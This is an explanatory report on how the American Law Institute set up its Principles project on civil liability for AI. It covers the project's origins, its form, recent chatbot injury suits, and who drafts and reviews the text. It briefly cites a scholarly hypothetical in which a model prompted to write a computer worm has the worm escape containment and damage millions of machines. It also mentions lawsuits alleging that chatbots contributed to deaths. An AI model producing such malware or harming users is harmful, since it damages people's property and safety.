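# How the American Law Institute Set Up Its Project on Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence

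## How the project began

Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence is a project of the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of American judges, lawyers and law professors. The ALI started it in October 2024 to work out how existing law on compensation for injuries applies when an AI system causes the harm, starting with bodily injury and property damage. The final text is years away. Only ALI members and project participants can read the drafts, so most of what outsiders know about the drafts comes from public remarks by Mark Geistfeld, the New York University law professor who leads the drafting.

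### The Institute and tort law

The American Law Institute was founded in 1923, after a committee under Elihu Root, George Wickersham and William Draper Lewis told the legal profession that American law was "unnecessarily uncertain and complex" and proposed a permanent organization to improve it, according to the Institute's *The Story of ALI*. Much of the trouble lay in the common law, which judges build up by deciding cases and which differs from state to state. The committee's remedy was the Restatement, a text that sets out the rules of one field as the decided cases show them. Goodwin Liu, a California Supreme Court justice speaking as a member of the Institute's governing board, the Council, recounted in *A Brief Introduction to the American Law Institute* (2024) that the committee wanted to begin with torts, partly because courts had made the idea of due care too elaborate. The first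 Restatement of Torts took sixteen years, and a third is now nearly complete.

A Restatement has no legal force of its own, but judges use it. According to Liu, the Restatement of Torts has been cited more than 90,000 times, with two-thirds of the citations coming from state courts. The next most cited, the Restatement of Contracts, has just over 38,000 citations. By 1950 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania alone had cited the torts volumes about 553 times, and on one point it had declared its own earlier decisions "no longer authority" where they conflicted with the Restatement. An Institute text can also start a new body of law. Geistfeld recalled in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a May 2026 podcast interview, that Section 402A of the second Restatement, on defective products, ran to about 14 pages. Courts built so much on it that by the 1990s the Institute needed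 more than 300 pages to restate the subject.

Judges can use a Restatement when their state has few decisions on a point, or contradictory ones. It gives them a worked-out rule that lawyers from opposing sides have already argued over, along with the cases behind it. Liu described 500 people in a ballroom debating drafts under parliamentary procedure. A draft becomes the Institute's position only after both the Council and the membership approve it.

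Tort law lets a person harmed by another's wrong sue for compensation. One common claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If a driver looks at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was careless. Products liability applies to those who sell defective goods. If the handle of a new kettle comes off and boiling water scalds the buyer, the buyer may win by showing that the kettle was defective, without showing that anyone at the factory was careless. Strict liability means having to pay for harm no matter how careful one was. Outside products cases, courts limit it to a few unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. A contractor who dynamites rock has to pay for the neighbor's cracked wall even if the crew did everything right.

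Negligence has the widest reach of these because it applies to every trade by default. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) pointed out that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them. In one of their examples, a developer's researchers test a new model by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment and damages property on millions of machines. The owners could sue the developer under existing law, without any statute about AI.

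### The conference in Palo Alto

Many people in the AI industry apparently did not see their position that way. Geistfeld said in the podcast that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, a research organization, came to think that AI companies were not taking their safety responsibilities seriously enough. They also thought the companies were too ready to assume that no regulatory framework could exist without federal legislation. The two organizations therefore hosted a conference in Palo Alto for industry insiders and invited a few torts scholars, including Geistfeld, to tell the insiders, "By the way, you're subject to tort liability right now."

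Geistfeld said that some of the insiders eventually told him they would welcome a more clearly specified framework, so that they knew what they were supposed to be doing. He then developed a proposal for the Institute "along with some people in the industry and Carnegie". Later in the interview he gave a more modest account, saying that the conference was about making AI as safe as it ought to be and that liability was one panel among many.

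Geistfeld said the meeting took place in the fall after ChatGPT came out, but gave no date. Judging by the season, hosts and agenda, it was almost certainly the meeting that Menaster (2024) summarized for RAND in *Foundation Model Convening*. RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted that meeting on November 10–12, 2023, to discuss foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build their own systems. Legal liability was on the agenda along with cybersecurity, developers' ethical norms, international governance, threat assessment and information-sharing, which fits Geistfeld's correction.

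Geistfeld referred to one of the hosts as the "Carnegie Foundation," but several institutions carry the Carnegie name. This was probably the Carnegie Endowment, which co-hosted the 2023 meeting, although the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave a grant toward an earlier Institute project on the data economy. The Endowment's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, also belonged to the Institute. His CV of August 2024 lists membership since 2008 and a seat on the Council from 2014 to 2024 (Cuéllar, 2024). Elihu Root helped found both organizations, the Endowment in 1910 and the Institute in 1923.

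Geistfeld is the only source for the claim that the conference led to the proposal. He did not name the companies or describe what their people contributed. The Institute did not mention the conference, Carnegie or the companies when it announced the project, nor did its director in the letter explaining the project to members.

### The Council's vote

The Council met on October 17 and 18, 2024, eleven months after the RAND and Carnegie meeting, and approved the project that month. The American Law Institute announced the project on October 22 in *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In the announcement, Diane Wood, the Institute's director, argued that many industries would adopt AI over the next decade and that liability questions were becoming more pressing. She said that common-law principles of responsibility could guide decisions where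 no legislation applied, and that identifying those principles might also help avoid conflicts between federal and state law.

In *A New Era of Legal and Ethical Considerations*, a letter to members that fall, Wood (2024) addressed the concern that the Institute takes years to finish a project while AI keeps changing. She answered that the Institute knew tort law and could quickly bring together experts from private practice, government, universities and industry. She also hoped the subject would push the Institute to experiment with new ways of writing and updating its texts, but she did not say what those ways might be.

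Geistfeld gave his own reasons in the announcement. Courts already had their first cases about chatbots and other generative AI, but most concerned copyright and privacy. Because there were too few cases for a Restatement, the project takes the form of Principles. He expected several features of AI to strain existing doctrine. A general-purpose system has no single use against which to judge its safety. It is often hard to tell how the system reached a decision, even when the resulting harm is obvious. Many companies may have helped build it, some of them using openly available code, and it may act with growing autonomy across many industries at once.

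He also said the project could help lawmakers. Influential state legislatures were considering AI bills, Congress was working on AI too, and federal regulators were acting under Executive Order 14110. President Biden had signed that order on October 30, 2023, less than two weeks before the RAND and Carnegie meeting. It directed federal agencies to write standards and guidance on AI, and it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, three months after the Institute's announcement.

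So one of the efforts Geistfeld had hoped to inform ended before the drafting had got far. The states continued to legislate, and by May 2026 he could point to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large AI companies to disclose the safety measures they use on their powerful models. He thought federal regulation had changed little since he advised the European Commission on American regulation, while the European Union was developing its AI Act. Wood's argument about decisions "in the absence of applicable legislation" was therefore stronger in 2026 than when she made it, at least at the federal level.

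### What was already in print

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, had covered some of this ground before the Council voted. A law blogger had reposted its summary by October 9, 2024, in *AI Liability* (2024). The 65-page primer, written for AI developers, policymakers and other readers without legal training, explains the claims that victims of large-scale harm might bring against a developer. It starts with negligence, including a developer's liability when a third party misuses its model, and then covers products liability, including whether an AI system is a product at all. Next come strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and then public nuisance, a claim for interference with rights that the public holds in common. The last chapter covers two possible defenses: the First Amendment,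 and Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from much liability for what their users post.

The primer, which came from one of the conference's hosts, was meant to help such readers understand what liability AI development may bring and how to reduce it. Its message was close to that of the Palo Alto panel. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, later became the project's associate reporter and shared the drafting with Geistfeld.

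In a May 2024 article, Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and Anderljung had already argued that tort law would be a useful stopgap until regulation arrived and a useful supplement afterward, though they would have chosen regulation if forced to pick one. They saw several limits to tort law. A victim whose bank password is stolen may never learn that AI played a part. A catastrophe may cost more than the company that caused it is worth, so the threat of damages cannot induce enough care. And courts had decided few cases, if any, on developers of general-purpose models, so it was unclear what their duty of care required and when they would be liable for someone else's misuse. In a later article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argued that as long as regulation of foundation models remains weak, the common law of torts will largely govern frontier AI development.

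Opinion was divided on how far tort law would have to change. In Canada, the British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* announced a report whose committee rejected the suggestion that AI needs an entirely new law of torts and did not accept strict liability as the only solution. Some American scholars wanted to go further. *Carnegie Award for Scholarship on AI and Liability* (Cedarbaum and Crockett, 2024) reported in November 2024 that the Carnegie Endowment had received more than two dozen papers in that year's competition on AI and liability. One finalist, Gabriel Weil, argued that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe so large that nobody could pay for it. He proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases that courts can compensate, so that companies would take the larger risk into account in advance. He also suggested that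 courts might treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous.

There was already plenty of legal analysis by the time the Institute acted. But a court can treat an article or a primer as the opinion of the people who wrote it. An Institute text, if it is approved, has the support of judges and practicing lawyers who voted on it.

### The industry's part

People from the AI industry helped write the proposal for a text about the industry's own liability. This raises the suspicion of capture, where companies gain control of the rules that should restrain them.

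The structure of tort law gives some reason to worry. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought it harder to capture than a regulatory agency, because a company would have to sway many courts in many states, though they noted that industry groups have long lobbied legislatures for "tort reform". A single text that courts all over the country consult takes away part of that protection, since it gives companies one place to press their case. The pressure need not be crude, either. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so whoever helps to describe reasonable practice also influences who loses. Lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the project's advisers, on the list in the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). So are a RAND researcher and Cuéllar, who joined the board of the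 company Inflection AI in 2024. (Cuéllar's CV of that August already lists the Council seat as a past one, two months before the vote.)

If Geistfeld's account is right, the initiative came from people who thought the companies too lax, and the companies became interested in a clearer framework only after lawyers had told them that injured people could already sue. That order of events suggests that the companies did not start the project to protect themselves. A company that mainly wanted to escape liability would do better to seek a statute, which would override the common law, than to help start a project that Geistfeld expects to last a decade. He also argued in the podcast that a one-sided text would lose its effect, because courts defer to the Institute for its skill with existing law and have no reason to defer to rules it makes up. As the project's reporter, he is defending his own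 work, but the Institute does depend on the trust of judges, and the advisers also include judges and trial lawyers.

The available evidence best supports the view that the companies wanted clarity, but clarity also benefits a defendant financially. A company that knows what reasonable care requires can budget for it, insure against the remaining risk and show a jury that it complied. The companies probably wanted a clear rule and would have liked a lenient one, and they were able to give their views at the start. Their drafts of the proposal, or even the names of the people who worked on it, would be better evidence of what they wanted. So would the principles, if they define reasonable care as whatever the leading companies already do.

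## Why it is written as Principles and not a Restatement

The Institute writes Restatements, Principles and model statutes. They differ in their intended audience and in how closely drafters must follow decided cases.

### The two forms

A Restatement is mainly for courts. In its style manual, the American Law Institute (2015) describes a Restatement as reflecting the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court". Reporters, the scholars who draft the Institute's projects, rely mainly on the decisions of American courts and generally treat the states as one jurisdiction. They consider which rule most courts follow, whether recent decisions are moving away from it, which rule fits best with the rest of the law, and which works better. In the manual's example, 30 states have adopted one rule, but the 20 that considered the issue most recently adopted another. A reporter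 may recommend the newer rule, but has to tell readers that most courts reject it and explain the choice. Project advisers often believe that a Restatement has to follow the majority, but in the Institute's *Clarifying the Nature of the ALI's Work* (2017), its director at the time, Richard Revesz, called that a misconception.

Principles are mainly for legislatures, government agencies and private bodies such as companies. They can also address courts "when an area is so new that there is little established law". Their drafters use statutes and regulations as well as cases, and may recommend what the law or an institution's practice should be, even if no court could carry out the recommendation.

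Principles and Restatements are also worded differently. *Toward Clearer Guidance on Drafting Principles of the Law* (Revesz, 2019) explains that the black letter of a Restatement, its short numbered rules, uses a judge's voice so that a court can copy a rule straight into an opinion. Principles use the Institute's own voice and usually the word "should". For example, one set of Principles recommends that company directors "should" be independent, and a company that ignores the Principles may face no legal consequences. A Restatement would state that directors "are" independent, and a model statute that they "must" be.

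The American Law Institute has completed projects in both forms, Restatements and Principles. The third Restatement's volume on products liability, published in 1998, covers commercial sellers' liability for harm from their products and replaced section 402A of the second Restatement, according to the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The Principles of the Law of Family Dissolution were published in 2002. Under one of their recommendations, part of what each spouse owned before the wedding would count as shared property when a long marriage ends. Each state would set the required length of marriage and the formula. In the foreword, quoted in Jenkins Law Library's *Principles of the Law*, the director offers the text as guidance "to legislatures as well as to courts".

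### The lack of cases

Geistfeld chose Principles because, by October 2024, courts had hardly begun to decide injury claims about AI. Copyright and privacy suits about AI would not have helped, because the American Law Institute had separate Restatement projects under way on those subjects and on defamation. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that a Restatement on AI injuries would have been "overly skeletal".

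The existing Restatement did not help much either. Section 19 of the 1998 volume defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other items, such as electricity, can count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property, so a downloaded program may or may not be a product. The lawyer who blogs as Bexis (2022) pointed out that the reporters of 1998 had found "no cases on point" about software, apart from a passing remark in a 1991 appeals decision, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. The judges suggested that software might be a product if it failed to do what its designers intended, but the case was about a book, and they refused to extend products liability to the ideas in it. Because there was so little case law, Geistfeld said, the Institute wrote no rule on software and left the question to the courts.

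The answer matters to an injured person because a claim over a service requires proof of carelessness. Many courts have dismissed products claims against software suppliers, and Reed Smith's *Courts redefining software as product generates new risks* attributes this partly to the word "tangible" in section 19. New Jersey's products liability statute does not define "product", so when a plaintiff there sued over a risk-assessment algorithm, the trial judge turned to section 19. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the federal appeals court approved that approach and agreed that the algorithm was not a product. Courts were using the 1998 definition to decide software cases even though its drafters had left open whether software was a product.

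### Rulings since 2024

Courts have decided more cases since the project began. One is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a teenager who had used the company's chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The National Law Review reported that the judge refused in July to certify the question for an early appeal.

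Courts ruling on other kinds of software have moved in a similar direction but use different tests. Bexis (2025) contrasted courts that look at particular features of an app with a Florida federal court that treated the entire dating app Grindr as a product in August 2024. The Florida court relied on how the company had designed, mass-marketed and made money from the app. Geistfeld said that verdicts came down in the spring of 2026 in suits that treated social media algorithms as defective products.

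Courts have so far resolved few of the legal questions raised by the growing number of suits against OpenAI. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling concerned the suit's overlap with state court cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow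 Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the parties were still arguing in October 2026 over whether the First Amendment protects the company. That month the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits.

Geistfeld's premise is weaker than it was in 2024, though it probably still holds. Injury cases now exist, and one judge, in *Garcia*, has ruled on much the same question that the 1998 Restatement left open. But that ruling came at a stage when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and it was a federal trial judge's reading of state law, which no state court has to follow. A handful of such orders does not establish a majority rule. Most also concern conversations with chatbots, so they would be of limited help to a court deciding whether a developer must pay for a computer network wrecked by its AI agent.

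More filings may not fill the gap soon. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the vast majority of tort suits end in dismissal or settlement, and almost none produce a precedent for other courts. If enough precedents appear, the Institute could turn the project into a Restatement. Several of its projects began as Principles and became Restatements, according to the Federalist Society's *Principles and Restatements*.

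### Principles that read like a Restatement

The AI project is unusual among Principles. Many Principles recommend best practices, but Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that his text "reads just like a restatement until you get to the reporter's notes". It has black-letter rules, comments explaining them, and notes on sources. A Restatement's notes list the decisions for and against a rule, whereas the notes in the AI text show that the drafters are, he said, "just reasoning our way to these conclusions". They start from the third Restatement of Torts, which has thousands of pages of rules and supporting cases, and ask what its rules require when the facts involve AI.

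Geistfeld gives the example of a company that trains a diagnostic model only on data from white men. The company can foresee that the model will miss tumors in other patients. Tort law already requires reasonable care against foreseeable risks of injury, so a drafter can conclude that the company must take care in choosing its training data, even if no court has decided such a case.

Geistfeld disagreed with the podcast host's suggestion that Principles are more about projecting what the law ought to be. He said his subject was what "existing law as adapted to the new technology would require", and that the Institute would probably never approve rules made up from scratch. His approach is closer to that of a judge with a novel case than to that of the 2002 divorce reforms. Applying negligence to a developer who ignored a known danger takes little adaptation, but deciding which kinds of information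 count as a product takes much more, and two careful lawyers could start from the same Restatement and disagree.

The wording Geistfeld described also sounds like a Restatement. His first principle is that common-law principles of tort liability apply to AI models and systems, and another is that whoever distributes one has an obligation of reasonable care. Neither uses the "should" that Revesz recommended. Geistfeld was paraphrasing in an interview, so the drafts may read differently. Revesz also allowed exceptions if readers could understand the reason for them. An exception is reasonable here because judges are likely to need the text before most legislatures act, and they can use sentences already written the way a judge would write them.

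The American Law Institute explains that neither its Council nor its members vote on reporter's notes, which are not necessarily its official opinion. This matters less in a Restatement, because a skeptical judge can look up the cases in the notes. If the AI project's notes contain much of the reasoning, the members will vote on conclusions without adopting all of the argument for them. The drafters could avoid this problem by putting the main steps of the argument in the comments, which the members do vote on.

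### What the form may cost in authority

Section 402A shows that a Restatement can adopt a broad rule with little support from case law. In 1964 the Institute approved a rule that made sellers liable for physical harm from "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, however careful the seller had been. Drafts from 1961 and 1962 had covered only food and products for intimate bodily use. William Prosser, the reporter, cited forty cases to show that courts were moving toward the broader rule. According to *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025), the law professor George Priest checked those cases two decades later and found that only three clearly supported strict products liability and five more possibly did. In the other thirty-two, courts had only relaxed the old requirement that the victim have a contract with the seller and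 allowed recovery for negligence or breach of an implied warranty.

Hardly anyone noticed at the time. Fourteen states adopted the rule within three years, and about three times as many had done so after a decade. The Institute's reputation as a conservative body helped, because lawyers could cite the section to judges who might have distrusted a professor's theory. But by Priest's account, most scholars already favored strict liability and judges found the idea itself attractive, so the Restatement label was only part of the reason the rule spread. Priest also argued that the drafters meant only to simplify claims about manufacturing faults, such as a badly made bottle that explodes, and that courts then extended the rule to designs and warnings. Other scholars dispute this reading of the drafters' intentions.

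The Family Dissolution Principles did much worse. A 2008 study, reported in the ABA Journal's *Worth the Effort?*, found that only about 100 cases had cited them since work on the project began in 1990. Courts rejected the proposals more than one and a half times as often as they accepted them. Only West Virginia had enacted legislation that referred to any part of the Principles. Robin Fretwell Wilson, a critic of the project who co-wrote the study, thought the Institute had gone too far ahead of the law. Ira Ellman, the project's chief reporter, replied that the study's method missed the real effect on lawmakers and courts, and called the idea that there had been virtually none "really quite silly".

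This evidence comes from one project, and a critic helped do the counting. Family law also varies a lot from state to state and leaves much to the judge's discretion, so the same proposals might also have failed as a Restatement. If Wilson's explanation is right, the AI project has better prospects, because Geistfeld is trying to stay close to existing doctrine. Still, the Principles label probably makes the project less persuasive. Balganesh (2022) observed in *Relying on Restatements* that law students learn early that Restatements are "highly persuasive". A lawyer who cites the AI Principles can rely less on the name and will have to persuade the judge that the reasoning is sound.

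### The charge of making law

Critics have long accused the Institute of making law while claiming to describe it. The best-known attack came from Justice Antonin Scalia in *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), where the Supreme Court's majority had relied on a recent Restatement about the recovery of unjust gains. Scalia wrote that modern Restatements had "abandoned the mission of describing the law" and instead set out hopes for it, and that courts should give such texts no weight as evidence of current law.

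The American Law Institute (2016) replied that Scalia had cited its newer Restatements seven times in the two terms around that case, and cited them again afterward. That shows he found them useful but doesn't answer his objection. Revesz made a better argument in The ALI Adviser, pointing out that a rule followed by only a minority of states is already the law in those states. He also defended the section Scalia had criticized, saying that it drew a clear rule from cases whose outcomes were generally consistent but poorly explained. And he thought a Restatement could sometimes anticipate questions that no court had decided. If he was right, the Institute could perhaps have stretched the Restatement form to cover AI, but almost every page would have been open to Scalia's objection.

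The Institute's draft Restatement on consumer contracts had recently drawn objections that it contained a standard no court had ever used, and the Federalist Society post argued that the Institute should call the text Principles. Victor Schwartz, a lawyer and Institute member, agreed. He told Malfitano, in *American Law Institute 'at a crossroads' as it works on newest Restatement*, that the law was "inchoate" and that the Institute had traditionally used Principles for such subjects. Opposition came from business lawyers and also from the attorneys general of 23 states, who complained in 2019 that the draft ignored precedent and gave consumers no real protection. The Institute kept the label and eventually adopted the text. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns to limit liability, lists the Restatement in *American Law Institute* as evidence that a scholarly body has turned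 to advocacy.

In its AI project, the Institute has done what these critics asked. The label "Principles" is more candid than "Restatement" would be, because it lets judges know that the courts have not settled the matter. But a lawyer can quote one sentence of black letter in a brief without the cover or the notes, and if that sentence is written the way a judge would write it, it will look like settled law. The Institute's style manual already has a partial remedy. Each comment in the Institute's Principles of Corporate Governance began by explaining how far the black letter matched actual law, and the manual instructs reporters on comparable projects to do the same. If Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan follow that instruction, judges will be able to see which principles courts have already applied to AI and which ones the drafters worked out themselves.

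## Who drafts the text and who reviews it

Forty-nine advisers and about 270 other Institute members can read and criticize what Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan write, but they cannot vote on it in that role.

### The two reporters

Geistfeld, who teaches torts, products liability and insurance, came to AI through self-driving cars. His 2017 article in the California Law Review, "A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles," covers state tort law, car insurance and federal safety regulation. He told Consumer Finance Monitor that existing doctrine could handle crashes involving self-driving cars, but that applying it felt like taking a final exam on everything he knew about products liability. The article led to his work for the European Commission.

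He also knew how the Institute reviews drafts. He had been an adviser on two parts of the third Restatement of Torts, the medical malpractice volume and the concluding provisions, according to NYU Law's *Mark Geistfeld named as Reporter for ALI's new Principles of the Law*. He has a doctorate in economics, which helps with questions such as how liability affects the price of insurance. He had also written the proposal, so any other reporter would have been carrying out his plan.

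Ramakrishnan, an associate professor, writes on torts, AI regulation, constitutional law and moral philosophy, among other subjects. The Institute named only Geistfeld when it announced the project in October 2024. Ramakrishnan, as associate reporter, introduced the project with Geistfeld at the May 2025 annual meeting, in a session recorded in the American Law Institute's *Part Three* (2025). The Institute probably appointed him between those dates.

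Geistfeld still works as an expert witness and consultant in tort and insurance cases. The American Law Institute's *Policy Statement and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest with Respect to Institute* (2020) counts expert testimony and legal advice among the outside work most likely to cause a conflict. The Institute permits such work because it pays reporters too little to demand that they give it up. A reporter must tell the director about work that could cause or appear to cause a conflict, both before taking the post and before accepting new work. If the director sees a likely conflict and no satisfactory solution, the reporter should turn the work down or withdraw from it. Anyone reading a draft can ask the Institute for the reporters' written disclosures, although it may withhold parts of them.

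### The advisers

As director, Wood chooses the advisers in consultation with the reporters, and the Council or its executive committee approves them. According to the American Law Institute's *Project Life Cycle*, the Institute picks them for their knowledge of the subject or a special perspective. They serve three-year terms, which the director can renew or cut short.

The American Law Institute listed 49 advisers in December 2026. Grouped by the employer or court given for each, they divide as follows.

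| Background | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 17 | Harvard, Stanford, Fordham, Oxford |
| Companies | 13 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Salesforce |
| Courts, including retired judges | 8 | Federal appeals courts, state supreme courts |
| Law firms | 8 | Sidley Austin, Susman Godfrey |
| Research and civil society | 3 | RAND, EqualAI |

Six of the 13 company advisers work for developers of large AI models: Che Chang at OpenAI, Rebecca Jacobs and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic, Andy Song at Google, Thomas Lue at Google DeepMind and Rob Keele at xAI. In April 2026 the American Law Institute still listed Cuéllar at the Carnegie Endowment. Since then, another adviser, Harold Kim, has moved from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, to the accounting firm KPMG. Other company advisers work for businesses that use AI or sell unrelated products, such as the food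 company Mondelez.

Among the law-firm advisers, Stephen Herman, Larry Stewart and Justin Nelson are best known for representing plaintiffs. The other five come from firms that work mostly for companies. Philip Dawson's company, Armilla AI, sells insurance against failures of AI systems. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Miriam Vogel of EqualAI come from civil society groups. Three of the academics teach in Europe: Sandy Steel at Oxford, Gerhard Wagner in Berlin and Christiane Wendehorst in Vienna. The judges include three from federal appeals courts and Carolyn Kuhl, a trial judge in Los Angeles who also sits on the Council.

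In May 2026 Geistfeld said the group had "about 60 people, let's say". He may have been rounding up, or counting others who can come to the meetings. Under the American Law Institute's *Rules of the Council* (2025), the Institute's president is an adviser on every project and any Council member may attend. The Institute also lists Laura Foggan, an insurance lawyer, between the advisers and the consultative group. She is probably a liaison, who follows the project for an outside organization.

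### The members consultative group

Any Institute member can join the members consultative group at any time, without being selected. Members don't need to know tort law or AI. The Institute wants them to read drafts as generalists, the way the eventual audience will.

The AI project's group grew from about 190 people in April 2026 to about 270 in December. It includes lawyers from Google, Amazon and the Product Liability Advisory Council, an association of manufacturers. It also includes lawyers from the AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union, several large plaintiffs' firms and Burford Capital, which finances lawsuits. Dozens of law professors and many judges have joined.

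Members of the consultative group, like the advisers, can speak at meetings or email comments, and the reporters decide what to do with the advice. Everyone in the group belongs to the Institute and can therefore vote at its annual meeting, but advisers need not be members and can vote there only if they are. Membership is hard to get because the Institute allows at most 3,000 elected members, and a candidate needs a sponsor, normally two more supporters, and a record of high achievement in the law.

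### From first draft to official text

The reporters begin with a Preliminary Draft, which usually covers only part of the project. In the AI project, the advisers and the consultative group discuss this draft at a joint meeting. Once the director thinks the material is ready, the reporters revise it into a Council Draft.

The Council is the first body that can block a draft. The American Law Institute's *Bylaws* (2016) set its size at between 42 and 65 members. A third of them make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. In January 2026, the Council told the reporters on election litigation to revise their opening chapter. That month it also held back four sections of a draft on foreign relations law and approved the rest. The Institute's spring newsletter, which opens with David Levi's *Reflections on a Shared Endeavor*, covers both decisions.

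If the Council agrees, the reporters prepare a Tentative Draft for the annual meeting in May. At least 400 members must register for a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides. A member who proposes a change normally gets five minutes to argue for it, the reporters get five to answer, and other speakers get three each. The members can approve a draft in part. In May 2026 they approved all but one of the corporate governance sections presented to them, and the remaining section goes back to the reporters. The Council can also send the members a Discussion Draft, which they debate without voting.

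The Council may submit a text to the members without endorsing it, but must eventually approve it. Once the Council and the members have both approved the text, lawyers can cite the Tentative Draft as the Institute's current position, even though the reporters may still edit it. The Institute publishes the bound volume only after both bodies have approved every part, which can take years.

Courts sometimes adopt parts of an Institute project before the bound volume is published. The Institute began its Restatement on tort remedies in 2019, and the members approved it in stages between 2022 and 2026. The Institute's summer 2026 newsletter reports that the Supreme Court of Hawaii has already adopted the Restatement's approach to punitive damages. Courts could likewise adopt parts of the AI text while the reporters are still drafting the rest.

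### How far the AI text has got

Members had not voted on any part of the AI text by the end of the May 2026 annual meeting. The six projects the Council took up in January 2026 did not include AI. The summer newsletter listed the project as ongoing and invited more members to join its consultative group.

The work so far has been on Preliminary Drafts. The American Law Institute set a joint meeting of advisers and consultative group for March 7, 2025, in a notice titled *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. It called another for June 26, 2026, on Zoom, to review material that the reporters had partly redrafted after a lukewarm first reception. It then scheduled a full-day meeting in Philadelphia on October 30, with a new Preliminary Draft. Consultative groups normally meet no more than once a year, so two meetings in about four months suggest that the Institute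 is trying to hurry. Geistfeld said in May that everyone on the project was "keenly aware of the need for speed".

The members can normally vote no earlier than their next annual meeting, in Houston in May 2027, and only if the Council has approved a draft by then. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take "easily a decade", which means until about 2034. The podcast's host, who worked on the consumer contracts Restatement, recalled that it took nine years, so the estimate is plausible.

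Geistfeld also expects the Institute's standing to give the text influence much earlier, and said that courts "will cite preliminary drafts and things like that". He was probably using "preliminary drafts" loosely, because the Institute gives Preliminary and Council Drafts only to project participants and the Council. It releases later drafts to the public after an annual meeting, so unless it makes an exception, a judge outside the project will have no draft to cite before mid-2027.

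### Company lawyers as reviewers

The list of advisers gives mixed evidence on whether business has captured the project. Business has 18 of the 49 seats, counting 13 advisers from companies and five from firms that mostly serve companies, while lawyers known for suing on behalf of plaintiffs have three. No organization of injured people or consumers has a seat. But academics and judges together hold 25, a bare majority, and companies disagree among themselves. For example, a business that buys an AI system may want the developer to pay when the system fails. When the podcast host asked whether the big technology companies and chipmakers had a voice, Geistfeld called the group "highly representative", though the Institute's lists include nobody from Microsoft, Meta or Nvidia.

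The Institute requires members to "leave client interests at the door" and to speak and vote according to their own convictions. A member who represents a client in Institute proceedings can lose membership. Stephanie Middleton, the Institute's deputy director, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Leaving Clients at the Door* that members may still voice views they formed while working for clients. In its conflicts policy, the Institute also asks advisers, whether or not they are members, for the objectivity of a legal scholar. Advisers who know that a change could materially benefit a client must disclose this, but they need not name the client.

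This rule is hard to apply to a lawyer who has only one client. Someone who has spent years defending OpenAI may sincerely believe that a broad duty of care would be bad law, and can say so without breaking the rule. The other participants at least know where that lawyer works, whereas a partner at a law firm may have several AI companies as clients and never have to identify them. The Institute also keeps its deliberations about suspending or expelling members confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it enforces the rule.

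The limits on the advisers' power probably protect the project better. Advisers have no vote on the draft as advisers, so OpenAI's lawyer can change a sentence only by persuading Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. The Council and the members then have to accept the change.

That arrangement drew complaints in the copyright project. In May 2025, shortly before the members approved the last sections of the Restatement, more than a third of the participants resigned and asked the Institute to take their names off it. They included professors, practicing lawyers and the American Bar Association. Thom Tillis and Adam Schiff (2026), the Republican and the Democrat who lead the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Intellectual Property, took up the complaints in a letter to Wood the following February. The senators wrote that the reporters had "virtually unlimited discretion" over the wording that went to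 the Council and could ignore both advisers and case law. They had heard that many of those who resigned were not Institute members and so could not speak or propose amendments at the annual meeting. They also doubted that a Council and membership of generalists could follow the technical disputes.

Wood and the project's leaders had already replied that strong disagreement is routine and that the process had worked as intended. The American Law Institute's president wrote in the *ALI Reporter* (2025) that no participant agrees with every section of a project. That is surely true, but it does not explain why so many people wanted their names removed.

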